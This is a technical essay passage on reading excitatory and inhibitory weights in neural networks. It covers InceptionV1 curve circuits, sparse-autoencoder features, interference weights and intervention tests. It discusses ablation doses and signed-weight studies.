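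The 85% figure probably overstates the problem for someone reading weights. La Rosa and colleagues call the judgement subjective, and the labels for the lowest activation range were usually generic, such as a list of colours, and also appeared in untrained networks. These weak activations may have no particular meaning. Some neurons also become more specific as they fire more strongly. For example, one responds to streets in general at low activations and to streets in particular settings at high ones. This extra detail isn't a second meaning, and it needn't make the weight's sign misleading.

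Rare meanings are easy to lose when sorting images into groups. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony et al., 2023) describes a neuron in InceptionV3 that responds to apples and to sports. A net-like pattern dominates three of the neuron's top images. The paper's method, which discards groups of fewer than five images, found two meanings for this neuron. The nets may be a third meaning or part of the sports meaning, but three images are too few to tell.

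Another useful check is whether the images on which the negative weight matters also affect many other targets. One can take the images with the largest inhibition through that weight and compute their total attribution to, say, 20 random neurons in the target's layer. Dividing each total by the summed activity of the earlier layer helps avoid simply finding busy images. If an image still ranks near the top for most of the 20 neurons, the inhibition may well be cancelling interference, and the reader should find out which input neurons supply the excitation before giving the negative weight a meaning.

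## Reading weights between sparse dictionary features instead of neurons

Checking a neuron for extra meanings takes time and must be repeated for each neuron. Sparse autoencoders are meant to deal with extra meanings across a whole layer at once, because each dictionary feature is supposed to have a single meaning. If they succeed, a reader could return to the Circuits team's original plan of reading excitation and inhibition from the weights, with dictionary features in place of neurons at both ends of each connection.

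### Dictionary features in InceptionV1

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on all five layers of early vision, using activations from ten positions in each ImageNet image. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many features as there were input neurons. To save compute, the autoencoders for mixed3a and mixed3b each covered only one branch of the layer. In mixed3b this was the 5x5 branch, where the curve detectors are concentrated.

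The ten curve neurons leave gaps between their preferred orientations. When Gorton tested the dictionary on synthetic curves, some features closely matched known neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps. These new features don't necessarily conflict with the original weight maps. If one were an equal mix of two neighbouring curve neurons, its incoming weight map would be the average of theirs. But a feature may also include neurons that nobody has been able to label, and then the original maps don't predict its weights.

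The dictionary also split mixed3b:359, a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. Of the three features most strongly tied to it, two responded to one orientation each, and the third responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on activity. The third feature's maximum activation fell and the maximums of the other two rose, which supports the suspicion. A connection to the third feature could therefore look important at one penalty setting and negligible at another, even though the network is the same.

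*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that the whole list of separate curve features is an artefact. Its method groups directions into blocks, so that one feature can have several dimensions. A single block in InceptionV1 covered curves of every orientation, and the position inside the block encoded the orientation. The axes inside a block are arbitrary and its coordinates can be negative, so a single weight between two blocks has no meaningful sign. One could still describe how a curve at one angle affects the response to a curve at another, as a function of the two angles. The Circuits team's grid of maps between four early and four late curve detectors is a coarse sample of this function. Fel and colleagues studied the activations and did not compute it.

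Features can also be spread across branches. Gorton later trained an autoencoder on all the branches of mixed3b together and found many such features, despite having expected each to stay within one branch. Measured by the positive entries of its direction alone, the most concentrated feature had about 80% of its strength on the 5x5 branch, and some features had almost none there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated. A map of the 5x5 branch alone would therefore leave out part of every feature, and getting all of a feature's incoming weights means adding up contributions from branches with different window sizes, including one with max pooling.

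Gorton judged the features by the images and synthetic curves that activate them, and did not test the weights between features in different layers. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) does not test such weights either, because it covers only one layer, mixed3b. It trains a dictionary on rotated and reflected copies of each image and sorts the layer's features into families. It shows, for example, that a line feature looks the same after half a turn, while a curve feature needs a full turn.

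*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) comes closer in the later layers. Its autoencoders cover mixed4a to mixed4e and keep only the 32 most active features at each position. The paper presents a circuit in which mixed4b features for animals facing left and right feed a mixed4c feature for animal faces, which feeds mixed4d features for fluffy white dogs and dog legs. This circuit resembles the dog-head circuit in *Zoom In*.

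Bozoukov describes finding such connections by removing the activation vector most related to a feature, finding the vector in the next layer that changes most, and matching it to a feature by cosine similarity. This can identify a strongly affected feature, but Bozoukov doesn't discuss which connections are excitatory and which are inhibitory. Bozoukov also credits Gorton with finding a circuit between features of mixed5a and mixed5b. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes line features that combine into curve features in a vision transformer, which uses attention instead of convolution. It describes the mechanism as similar to InceptionV1's.

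No published study seems to have re-described InceptionV1's curve or high-low frequency circuits using signed weights between dictionary features. The case for doing so depends on a formula from 2020 and on experiments with other kinds of networks.

### The weight between two features

*Zoom In* allowed from the start for connections between combinations of neurons. Take a source feature $s$ in one layer and a target feature $t$ in the next. Let $d_s$ be the direction that the source adds to its layer's activations, $W(i,j)$ the matrix of neuron weights at relative position $(i,j)$, and $e_t$ the direction along which the autoencoder reads the target from its own layer. The weight between the features is

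$$v_{s \to t}(i,j) = e_t^\top\, W(i,j)\, d_s.$$

Read from right to left, the formula starts with $d_s$, which gives the neurons that the source feature activates. $W$ converts their activity into changes in the next layer's pre-activations, and $e_t$ adds up those changes according to how much each neuron counts towards the target feature. The result is still a weight map, with one number per position. If both features are single neurons, the formula gives the ordinary weight.

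In the cat-and-car example, neuron 1 fires for cats and cars, neuron 2 fires for cats only, and the target has weights of +2 and −2 on them. The cat direction is therefore $(1, 1)$ and the car direction is $(1, 0)$. The target is a single neuron, so $e_t$ is just 1, and the weights are

$$v_{\text{cat}} = 2 \times 1 - 2 \times 1 = 0, \qquad v_{\text{car}} = 2 \times 1 - 2 \times 0 = 2.$$

The −2 that looked like inhibition by cats has disappeared, leaving a connection from cars. This is the same sum used earlier to calculate the net effect in this example, except that the dictionary supplies each neuron's response to cats and cars.

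The weight between two features is only as accurate as the directions the autoencoder learned for them. If it learned $(1, 0.8)$ for cats, the weight would be $2 - 1.6 = 0.4$, and cats would look mildly excitatory. Small errors in the directions matter most where large neuron weights cancel, which is also where a reader most needs the dictionary.

The choice of target direction can change the sign of a weight. Suppose the next layer also has one neuron for cats and cars and one for cats only, and the target is its car feature. A car adds $(1, 0)$ to that layer's activations. Reading along $(1, 0)$ would not separate cars from cats, since a cat activates the first neuron too. Reading along $(1, -1)$ gives 1 for a car and 0 for a cat. If a whisker feature raises the first neuron by 1 and the second by 2, its weight to the car feature is +1 along $(1, 0)$ and −1 along $(1, -1)$. The negative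 sign is the right one for whiskers' effect on the car feature's activation, because that activation is read along $(1, -1)$. Bozoukov's autoencoders use the same direction for adding a feature and for reading it, so they can't add a car along $(1, 0)$ and read it along $(1, -1)$.

The size of a feature weight also depends on the arbitrary choice of scale for each feature. Doubling a source feature's direction and halving its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged but doubles every outgoing weight. The signs don't change, but ranking connections by size is meaningless until the features have a common scale.

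### The ReLUs that the formula leaves out

Between adjacent layers, the sign of a neuron's weight is reliable because the only ReLU after it is the target neuron's own. But a dictionary feature usually spans several neurons, and each of them has its own ReLU between $W$ and $e_t$. On a particular image, the effective weight is

$$v_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{k\,:\,z_k > 0} e_{t,k}\,(W d_s)_k,$$

where $k$ runs over the neurons of the later layer and $z_k$ is the pre-activation of neuron $k$. The formula from *Zoom In* adds up all the neurons, whether they fire or not. Expanded weights had this problem when they skipped a layer, and feature weights have it even between neighbouring layers. In branches with a bottleneck, they skip two sets of ReLUs.

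Suppose the car feature reads along $(1, -1)$, and an upstream fur feature adds 1 to the pre-activations of both neurons. The feature weight is $1 - 1 = 0$. If other inputs put the second neuron's pre-activation at −3 while the first neuron is firing, fur raises only the first neuron's output. The car feature's input then goes up by 1, even though the displayed weight is zero.

The reading direction contains a −1 only because cats and cars share a neuron. Superposition therefore tends to give the target feature both positive and negative entries, which allow gating to reverse a sign. As with expanded weights, summing the positive products $e_{t,k}(W d_s)_k$ and the negative ones separately would show whether a reversal is possible.

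This check assumes that each target feature has its own ReLU. Bozoukov's autoencoders instead keep only the 32 most active features, so a feature can be set to zero because another became stronger, even if no weight connects them. This effect comes from the dictionary rather than from InceptionV1.

Researchers working on language models often avoid the gating problem with a transcoder, a dictionary trained to predict the output of a block of neurons from the block's input. Its features replace the neurons and their ReLUs. *Circuit Insights* explains that one transcoder feature's contribution to a later one is the source's activation on the current input times a fixed weight. This weight is the product of the direction the source writes and the direction the target reads. A more reliable version adds a factor for normalisation and attention that changes with the input. The paper also warns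 that weights alone can mislead for features that depend on context.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives a similar reason for using transcoders on images. Links between autoencoder features usually hold for a particular input or batch, which makes it hard to test whether a pathway describes the model's behaviour on all inputs. However, a transcoder's weights belong to a substitute network that only approximates the original. For InceptionV1, the substitute would have to predict something like the output of mixed3b from a whole window of mixed3a.

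The mismatch between features and ReLUs may be smaller than it sounds, because many transcoder features in language models are "neurons in disguise", according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). A feature that is a single neuron has one ReLU, and its weights are as trustworthy as that neuron's, but the dictionary adds little in that case. A dictionary is most useful for features spread over several neurons, and the weights of those features skip several ReLUs.

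### Why clean features need not have clean weights

Suppose we had a perfect dictionary and gating caused no trouble. Olah and colleagues argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025) that many of the weights between the features would still be interference weights, which have real effects but don't help the network. Their toy model compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to recover them:

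$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Each feature is present 2% of the time. The network only has to reproduce its input, so every feature should excite its own output and have no effect on the other 99. The weights between features are the entries of $U = W^\top W$. The 100 diagonal entries connect each feature to its own output, and the other 9,900 would ideally be zero.

A short calculation shows why they can't all be zero. Suppose every feature has a weight of 1 to its own output, so that the diagonal of $U$ adds up to 100. The eigenvalues of $U$ then also add up to 100, and because everything passes through 20 dimensions, at most 20 of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is therefore at least $100^2/20 = 500$. This equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of $U$. The diagonal accounts for 100 of it, so the other entries share at least 400, which gives

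$$\sqrt{400/9900} \approx 0.2$$

as the smallest possible root-mean-square size. Each feature would have weights to 99 unrelated outputs that are typically a fifth as strong as the one it needs. A better autoencoder wouldn't remove these weights, since the features in this model are exactly right by construction.

Interference between features is usually manageable because most features are absent at any given time. A negative bias keeps a ReLU's output at zero when one unrelated feature adds 0.2 to its input, but several such features at once can overcome the bias. The weights therefore contain many excitatory and inhibitory connections that rarely affect the output.

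Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the observed weight and the ideal weight, which the network would have if it did not need to compress its features. For example, an observed weight of −0.1 could consist of an ideal weight of +0.1 and interference of −0.2, in which case the interference would have reversed the weight's sign. Under the second definition, a weight is interference if removing it does not increase the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. This definition is easier to test, although testing every weight in a large model would take far too much computation.

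Comparing two training runs also helps distinguish useful weights from interference. When the team retrained the toy model from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. The Circuits team found similar high-low frequency patterns in several networks, which is some evidence of this kind for image classifiers. But in some versions of the toy model, both runs can settle on the same arrangement of features and therefore the same interference, so agreement between runs doesn't prove that a weight is useful.

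Ignoring small weights doesn't always remove interference, because interference weights can be large too. To show this, the team built a harder toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, where an output can depend on several inputs, and found that the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size. The team had seen a similar overlap in a language model, in the outgoing weights of a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text.

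The version most relevant to inhibition has correlated features, split into two sets of 100, and features from different sets never occur together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. If one set were for underwater scenes and the other for kitchens, no input would contain both fish and kettles, so the fish features would never suppress an active kettle feature. Someone reading the weights would still see strong inhibition from fish to kettles.

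The ReLU probably explains why the large weights are negative. When a fish is present, the correct output for kettles is zero. A large positive weight would wrongly turn on the kettle output, and training would correct it. A negative weight gives the correct output of zero whether it is −0.1 or −10, so training does not limit its size. In a ReLU network with superposition, large negative weights can therefore arise by accident more easily than large positive ones.

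This could affect the curve circuit too. Arcs that bulge in opposite directions rarely occupy the same position, so some of the negative weight between opposing curve features could have arisen by accident. But these weights may cancel the early detectors' weak responses to reversed curves, so the inhibition may not all be accidental.

Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat their note like early experiments shared at a lab meeting. The calculation above is independent of their experiments, but it doesn't measure how much interference a trained network contains.

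### Interference in a trained language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measures this in a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores each of the 4,096 tokens in its vocabulary as a possible next token. A transcoder with 4,096 features stands in for the model's ReLU neurons.

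The parts of the model pass information to each other through vectors of only 256 numbers. Multiplying out all the connections among tokens, positions, features and output scores gives about 331 million weights, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. Because the model has no normalisation layers, these weights plus a correction for the transcoder's errors reproduce its computation exactly.

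Some of these weights make no sense. To complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict that "E" follows "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, it makes the prediction worse, but the change is usually small because other parts of the model lower the score for "utions". Its influence on the predicted probabilities is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most influential weights from "IN".

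The example is strong evidence because tokens and output scores need no dictionary. An autoencoder can't have found the wrong feature for "IN", so the strange weight must come from how the model compresses its connections into 256 dimensions.

Turner, Wu and Batson scored weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the predicted probabilities would change without the weight, and helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. They found helpful and harmful weights at every size. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest positive weights raised the scores of pieces of Chinese characters, as one would expect, and the strongest negative ones lowered the scores of tokens in Latin script. For another feature, which responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, the largest weights went to Arabic script and were ineffective or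 harmful, though their size did not distinguish them from the first feature's weights.

Effectiveness was a better guide. The most effective weights were almost all helpful, and in every family of connections the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights, though, were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (natural-log units) per token. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing every token with equal probability, so the pruned model lost about 0.2% of the improvement over guessing. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more, except for the negative weights from features to output scores, where ranking by effectiveness had no such clear advantage.

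The remaining 30% is still about 100 million weights, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many of those effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Interference is therefore only part of what makes the weights hard to read. Turner, Wu and Batson think different features, such as ones for whole languages or parts of speech, might give a simpler description of the same computation.

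Inhibitory (negative) weights account for about 30% of the summed effectiveness of all the weights. This figure is rough, because the effects of separate weights don't simply add, but it suggests that treating negative weights as noise would discard much of the model's computation.

### A feature that relies on inhibition

One transcoder feature fires strongly at line breaks, mostly within repeated declarations in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position information that arrives through attention from earlier tokens nearly cancels their contribution. The remainder is roughly constant, so the large weights don't mean that the feature detects how far along the text is. The direct weight from the line-break token is positive but small, and the strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens, such as spaces.

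The negative weights are among the most helpful. Line breaks and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of input through attention, because both attend to pieces of code such as "public". This input indicates that the text is code, but it doesn't distinguish a line break from a space. The negative weights distinguish them by raising the attention input that a space needs to activate the feature.

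The feature has a JumpReLU, which outputs zero up to a threshold and passes larger values unchanged. As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 5 and the attention input is 6 for both tokens.

| Token | Direct weight | Attention input needed | Pre-activation | Output | Output without direct weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line break | +0.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Space | −3 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

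The weight of −3 determines whether the feature fires on a space, while the weight of +0.5 has little effect on whether it fires on a line break. The space is the language model's equivalent of a maximally tense image.

Unlike an ordinary ReLU, a JumpReLU can change its output by more than its input changes. In this example, a weight of −3 lowers the output by 6 because the JumpReLU drops straight to zero when its input falls below the threshold. Someone who looks only at the size of the weight times the activation can therefore underestimate inhibition in a dictionary with JumpReLUs.

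A gradient would miss this inhibition, as it does with ordinary ReLUs, because the feature is off on the space. To avoid this, the study removes the weight's contribution from the pre-activation and passes the result through the JumpReLU again:

$$\Delta f = f - \mathrm{JumpReLU}(f_{\text{pre}} - sw),$$

where $f$ is the feature's activation, $f_{\text{pre}}$ its pre-activation, $s$ the activation of the source and $w$ the weight. For the space this gives $0 - 6 = -6$. It is the same calculation as the actual effect of one neuron on another, with a JumpReLU in place of the ReLU.

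### What carries over to convolutional networks

The same cause of interference is present in any network that passes many features through few dimensions, as InceptionV1 does most obviously in its bottlenecks. Unlike the language model's 256-number vectors, the bottlenecks contain ReLUs, which can block interference on some images but can also block useful connections. The interference in the displayed weights may therefore differ a good deal from the interference that reaches the next layer.

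Features are probably also less crowded in early vision than in the language model, which has to fit 4,096 tokens and 4,096 features into 256 dimensions. Early vision has fewer kinds of things to detect, and Hamblin and colleagues found more signs of superposition in later layers. Interference should therefore be milder in the curve and high-low frequency circuits, but nobody seems to have measured interference weights in InceptionV1.

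Some evidence from another convolutional network suggests that superposition varies and matters. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied networks trained on images altered to fool them. In toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions, this training reduced superposition. In one comparison, an ordinary network had about twice as much average interference between features as a network trained this way. In ResNet18, autoencoders reconstructed the activations of versions trained this way more accurately at the same level of sparsity. Gorton and Lewis take this to mean less superposition, since they know of no other explanation. The measure is indirect and concerns features within a layer, so it doesn't show how many of the weights between layers are interference.

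In a convolutional network, an orderly weight map is also weaker evidence of a real connection between features than between neurons. An arc of positive weights between two curve neurons looks too orderly to be noise. But if an unrelated feature shares an early curve neuron, the formula gives that feature a fainter copy of the same arc, so an orderly map between two features can be interference. Comparing rotated versions of the same feature is more reliable, because the accidental copies would have to rotate with them, which is unlikely if each version shares its neuron with a different feature.

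The final layer of InceptionV1 is the easiest place to repeat the language-model experiment. The network averages each channel of mixed5b over all positions, then computes the class scores with a single set of weights. There is no ReLU between these steps, so the weight from a feature to a class is exact. One could look for large weights between features and classes that never occur together, as "IN" and "utions" never do.

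The test of helpfulness carries over as well, since both networks turn scores into probabilities in the same way. If a feature with average activation $s$ has a weight $w$ to class $j$, and the network gives that class a probability of $p_j$, removing the connection changes the loss on that image by

$$\Delta \ell = \log\!\left(1 - p_j\,(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + sw\,[\,j \text{ is the correct class}\,],$$

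where the bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. A positive result means that the connection was helping.

Inhibiting a class is useful mainly when the class would otherwise be a plausible wrong answer. For example, an inhibitory connection might have $sw = -1$, and the network might give the class it inhibits a probability of 1%. If the class is wrong for the image, removing the connection raises the loss by about 0.017, so the inhibition helps a little. If the class is right, removing the connection lowers the loss by about 0.98, so one such mistake cancels the benefit from about 58 images on which the inhibition was correct. If the class is wrong and already has a probability of one in a million, the connection makes almost no difference.

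Weights between features in the middle of the network are harder to test. Each feature weight combines many neuron weights, and changing one neuron weight alters the connections of every feature that uses it. No single weight in InceptionV1 can therefore be set to zero to remove just one feature weight. Removing it requires running the network with dictionaries at both layers and subtracting that one contribution, so any error in the dictionaries also affects the test.

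## Testing the sign of a connection by intervention

Weights between neurons are easier to test than weights between dictionary features because they are stored numbers that a researcher can change directly. The researcher can then check a reading of the weights as Olah and colleagues proposed, by predicting what an edit will do. Edits range from removing one connection to rebuilding a whole circuit by hand. Larger edits generally test more of a reading, but any edit can mislead if the researcher chooses the wrong images or replacement values.

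### Removing one connection

The smallest test sets one weight map to zero and measures how the target's output changes. Between adjacent layers, this test can't refute the sign of a weight, because the ReLUs already guarantee the direction of the effect. If removing a positive weight raised the target's output, the most likely explanation would be a bug. The test can still refute the claim that the connection matters, since a weight that looks large may change the output on very few images.

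The displayed sign may be wrong when the weight skips a bottleneck. The network stores no such weight, so the tester can't remove it directly and instead sets the source neuron to zero, lets the bottleneck neurons recompute, and measures the target. For neighbouring mixed layers, this removes only the connection being tested, because the target belongs to one branch and the source can't affect it any other way.

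When a neuron is several layers from its target, its activity reaches the target by several routes, and removing the neuron measures their combined effect. Testing a claim about one connection therefore requires editing that connection alone. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Žukowska, 2026) makes a similar distinction for vision transformers, noting that earlier methods found which neurons or features were relevant but did not model the connections between them.

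The tester also needs to decide in advance what would count as a refutation. Let $\hat c$ be the contribution that the displayed map predicts on an image patch, and $\Delta$ the source's actual effect on the target there. One simple score is the share of the total effect that has the predicted sign:

$$A = \frac{\sum_{\hat c\,\Delta > 0} |\Delta|}{\sum |\Delta|}.$$

A score near 1 supports the map. A score near 0.5 means the map predicts the direction of the effect about as well as chance, and a score near 0 means it is usually wrong.

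The score depends on which patches are used. Mixed3b:379 is silent on 89% of patches, so most effects in a random sample will be zero and a few patches may determine the score. The patches that excite the neuron most contain little that inhibits it. Maximally tense images have the opposite bias because they are selected for strong inhibition. It makes sense to report results for random patches and tense images separately, since random patches show how often a connection matters and tense images are a harder test of its sign.

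### Choosing the replacement value

Setting a neuron to zero may put the network in a state that no photograph would produce. To get more natural replacement values, Žukowska uses a pipeline that segments the photograph, cuts out the object and fills the gap with plausible background. The network then runs on both versions, and the connections outside the proposed circuit carry the values from the version without the object.

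Removing an object from the image and filling in the background keeps the activations realistic. But like replacement with an average, it can reverse the apparent sign of a connection by making the source neuron more active. For example, replacing a dog with lawn may make a neuron that responds to grass more active.

To avoid this mistake, we can divide the change in the target by the change in the source:

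$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z')}{a - a'},$$

where $a$ and $z$ are the source's activation and the target's pre-activation on the original image, and $a'$ and $z'$ are their values after the replacement. For a single weight between adjacent layers, with the other inputs fixed, this ratio is zero or has the sign of the weight whatever the replacement value.

The size of the effect still depends on the replacement. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the usual choices on a common scale. They worked with language models, using pairs of statements that differ in one detail, so that one is true and the other false. If a component has activation $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, then setting the component to $v$ corresponds to a dose of

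$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the component's value unchanged, a dose of −1 replaces it with its partner's value, and a dose of 0 sets it halfway between the two.

The same arithmetic applies to a photograph and a version with the object painted out. Suppose a source neuron's activation is 6 on the original and 2 on the edited version, and averages 3 over the dataset.

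| Replacement | Value | Dose | Change relative to painting out the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 | 0 |
| Dataset average | 3 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Painted version | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 1.5 |

Setting this neuron to zero changes its activation one and a half times as much as removing the object does. The ratio would be different on another photograph, so an average over many images mixes interventions of different strengths. The problem is smaller for a selective neuron such as a curve detector. If its activation is zero once the curve is gone, setting it to zero and using the painted version both give a dose of −1.

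### Measuring the effect further downstream

Many tests measure the network's output instead of the target neuron, which makes them weak evidence about the sign of a particular weight. For example, an early neuron may have a weight of +1 to a second neuron that has a weight of −2 to the score for "cat". While the second neuron is firing, more activity in the early neuron lowers the cat score, even though the early neuron's connection to the second neuron is excitatory.

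Melander and colleagues, who gave the same warning about contributions in ResNet-50, also developed contribution decomposition, a method for finding groups of channels that act together. They calculate how much each channel contributes to the top class score on each image, sum these contributions over positions, and train a sparse autoencoder on the resulting table of channels and images. The autoencoder represents each image's contributions as a combination of a few recurring patterns, called modes.

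They then tested the modes by intervention. For the class "black widow", they took the two modes that best matched the class and removed the 2% of channels that mattered most in them. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes barely changed. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise black widows and nothing else. Across ImageNet's classes, selecting channels this way worked better than selecting them by their activations, and it took fewer channels to remove a class completely.

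This is good evidence that the contributions identify channels the network needs for a class. It is much weaker evidence about inhibition, because Melander and colleagues used only the positive contributions to find the modes. They also summed each channel's contributions over positions before dropping the negative ones, so a channel with large positive and negative contributions, as those in early layers tend to have, could end up with a value near zero in the table. A channel can also help the network recognise a black widow by lowering the score for some other spider. Removing the channel would then reduce accuracy, even though that help isn't counted as a contribution to the black widow score.

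Tests on the final answer have a further complication. When researchers remove part of a language model, other parts often seem to compensate, which they call self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensation was there all along. They studied four language models that had to judge statements true or false, and in each model they found one or two neurons, the core, that accounted for a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They then measured how the contributions of later components changed as they varied the dose applied to the core. Over the range between the two natural activations, each contribution approximately followed a straight line,

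$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda,$$

where $E_r$ is component $r$'s contribution to the correct verdict. A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, which pushes against the verdict more strongly when the core's signal is stronger.

For instance, a core neuron might add 10 to the verdict directly while a counterweight responds to it by subtracting 4. Removing the core neuron also removes the counterweight's response, so the verdict falls by only 6. The counterweight was already subtracting 4 before the intervention, so the smaller drop is not a repair by the network, although it looks like one. Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core's signal. They chose the components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

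They also checked whether the weights alone could predict the slopes. Their statistic measures how closely the direction the core writes matches the directions a later component reads, compared with 2,000 random directions in the same layer. Its rank correlation with the size of the slope ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The statistic has no sign, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a component that reinforces the core.

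We shouldn't conclude from this that signed weights fail to predict signed effects, since the study didn't try to predict the sign from the weights. There is a good reason to expect trouble in these models, though. Each of their neurons multiplies two quantities,

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u,$$

where $g$ and $u$ are separate weighted sums of the neuron's inputs and $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of the ReLU. Raising $u$ raises the neuron's activation when $\sigma(g)$ is positive and lowers it when $\sigma(g)$ is negative. If $u$ is negative, raising $g$ will usually lower the activation as well. A positive weight in one of these sums therefore has no fixed direction of effect even on the next neuron. InceptionV1's neurons have a single weighted sum followed by a ReLU, so they don't have this problem.

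Counterweights may well exist in InceptionV1, however, and the dog-head circuit is a natural place to look for them. If its two pathways inhibit each other, then when Olah removed the right-facing head-and-neck detector, some left-facing neurons should also have been released from inhibition on images with evidence for both directions. We can't tell from the resulting misclassifications whether this happened, because the network may have lost evidence for the right answer, gained evidence for a wrong one, or both.

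The most direct version of the weight-editing test that *Zoom In* promised would set the negative weights between the two pathways to zero and leave all other weights unchanged. On a clear photograph of a dog facing left, activations should change very little. On an image with evidence for both directions, neurons in both pathways should become more active. If they don't, the pathways don't inhibit each other in the way the weights suggest.

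Olah and colleagues also say that the mutual inhibition gives the circuit some XOR-like properties. This suggests that when a composite image has a left-facing and a right-facing head in the same place, the pose-invariant neurons that combine the two pathways should respond less than one would expect from their responses to each head alone. The edit should remove most of that deficit. But some parts of a dog's head also influence the later detectors by more direct routes, so it would be safer to measure the neurons inside the pathways too.

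### Removing every weight of one sign

Removing all of a neuron's negative weights, much as in the virtual lesioning experiments of Hamblin and colleagues, tests the broader claim that inhibition makes the neuron selective. Between adjacent layers, this can only raise the neuron's output or leave it unchanged, so a rise is not evidence for the claim. The relevant evidence is which images start to activate the neuron. If the inhibitory reading is correct, the images that start to activate a curve detector should mostly contain curves of the wrong orientation.

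Removing the negative weights of mixed3b:379 might make it fire on nearly everything, but much of that change could come from losing a constant amount of inhibition, which a lower bias could replace. A useful control is therefore to remove the negative weights and lower the bias by the average inhibition they provided.

The table shows how this would work on three invented patches for a neuron with a bias of −20. The average inhibition over the three patches is 90.

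| Patch | Excitation | Inhibition | Original output | No negative weights | Constant inhibition of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred arc | 300 | 10 | 270 | 280 | 190 |
| Reversed arc | 120 | 150 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Texture | 60 | 110 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Without its negative weights, the neuron fires on all three patches. With constant inhibition, it doesn't fire on the texture, so that result doesn't depend on which inputs inhibit it. It now responds weakly to the reversed arc, because preventing that response takes more than average inhibition. These responses would be consistent with the view that the negative weights suppress responses to reversed arcs. That view would fail if constant inhibition worked as well as the original weights on every patch.

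In a large study of networks trained on ImageNet, Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce (*Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models*, 2026) removed either the positive or the negative inputs to a unit, then generated images that strongly excite the altered unit. Removing positive inputs disrupted the objects in these images and their coarse structure, while removing negative inputs mainly changed the background textures. This difference was larger in networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, persisted in networks trained without labels, and disappeared in networks whose activations could be negative.

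Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce conclude that positive weights emphasise objects and negative weights encode context. According to Papernotes' *Feature Segregation by Signed Weights in Artificial Vision Systems and Biological Models*, an online summary of the study, the main experiments altered the final layer's connections to 100 ImageNet classes. For each class, the researchers removed weights of one sign, starting with the largest in magnitude, until they had removed a chosen fraction of the total. They then used an image generator and an evolutionary algorithm to search for images that excited each unit, producing 20 images per unit and condition. Tests with an object detector and a measure of image similarity confirmed that removing positive weights did more damage than removing negative ones. Positive and negative weights were about equally numerous, so the difference wasn't due to having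 more of one kind.

### Images optimized to excite a neuron

The choice of images accounts for part of this difference. An image found by searching for a unit's strongest activation usually contains little that inhibits the unit, because inhibition lowers the activation. Removing the negative weights therefore has little effect on the unit's response to that image.

For a class score, we can work out how little. Let the score on image $x$ be

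$$f(x) = b + E(x) - I(x),$$

where $E$ is the total excitation, $I$ the total inhibition and $b$ the bias. Without the negative weights, the score is $g(x) = b + E(x)$. If $x^*$ is the image that maximises $f$, then

$$\max g \;\ge\; g(x^*) = \max f + I(x^*),$$

and therefore

$$I(x^*) \le \max g - \max f.$$

Removing the negative weights must raise the highest achievable score by at least the amount of inhibition on the original most exciting image. According to Papernotes, the rise was slight. If the searches came close to the true maximums, there was hardly any inhibition on the original images. Their backgrounds looked as they did partly because the search had avoided inhibition, and the negative weights may cause far more inhibition on ordinary photographs.

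Removing all the positive weights also necessarily makes the object disappear, whatever those weights represented. The remaining score is $b - I(x)$, which is highest for any image that activates none of the inhibitory inputs, and no object can add to it. Removing only some of the positive weights is more informative, because some excitation remains for the search to increase.

The changes in the background also have more than one explanation. Without the negative weights, content that used to inhibit the unit no longer lowers the search's objective. A new background may therefore contain something that used to inhibit the unit, or it may just no longer affect the unit.

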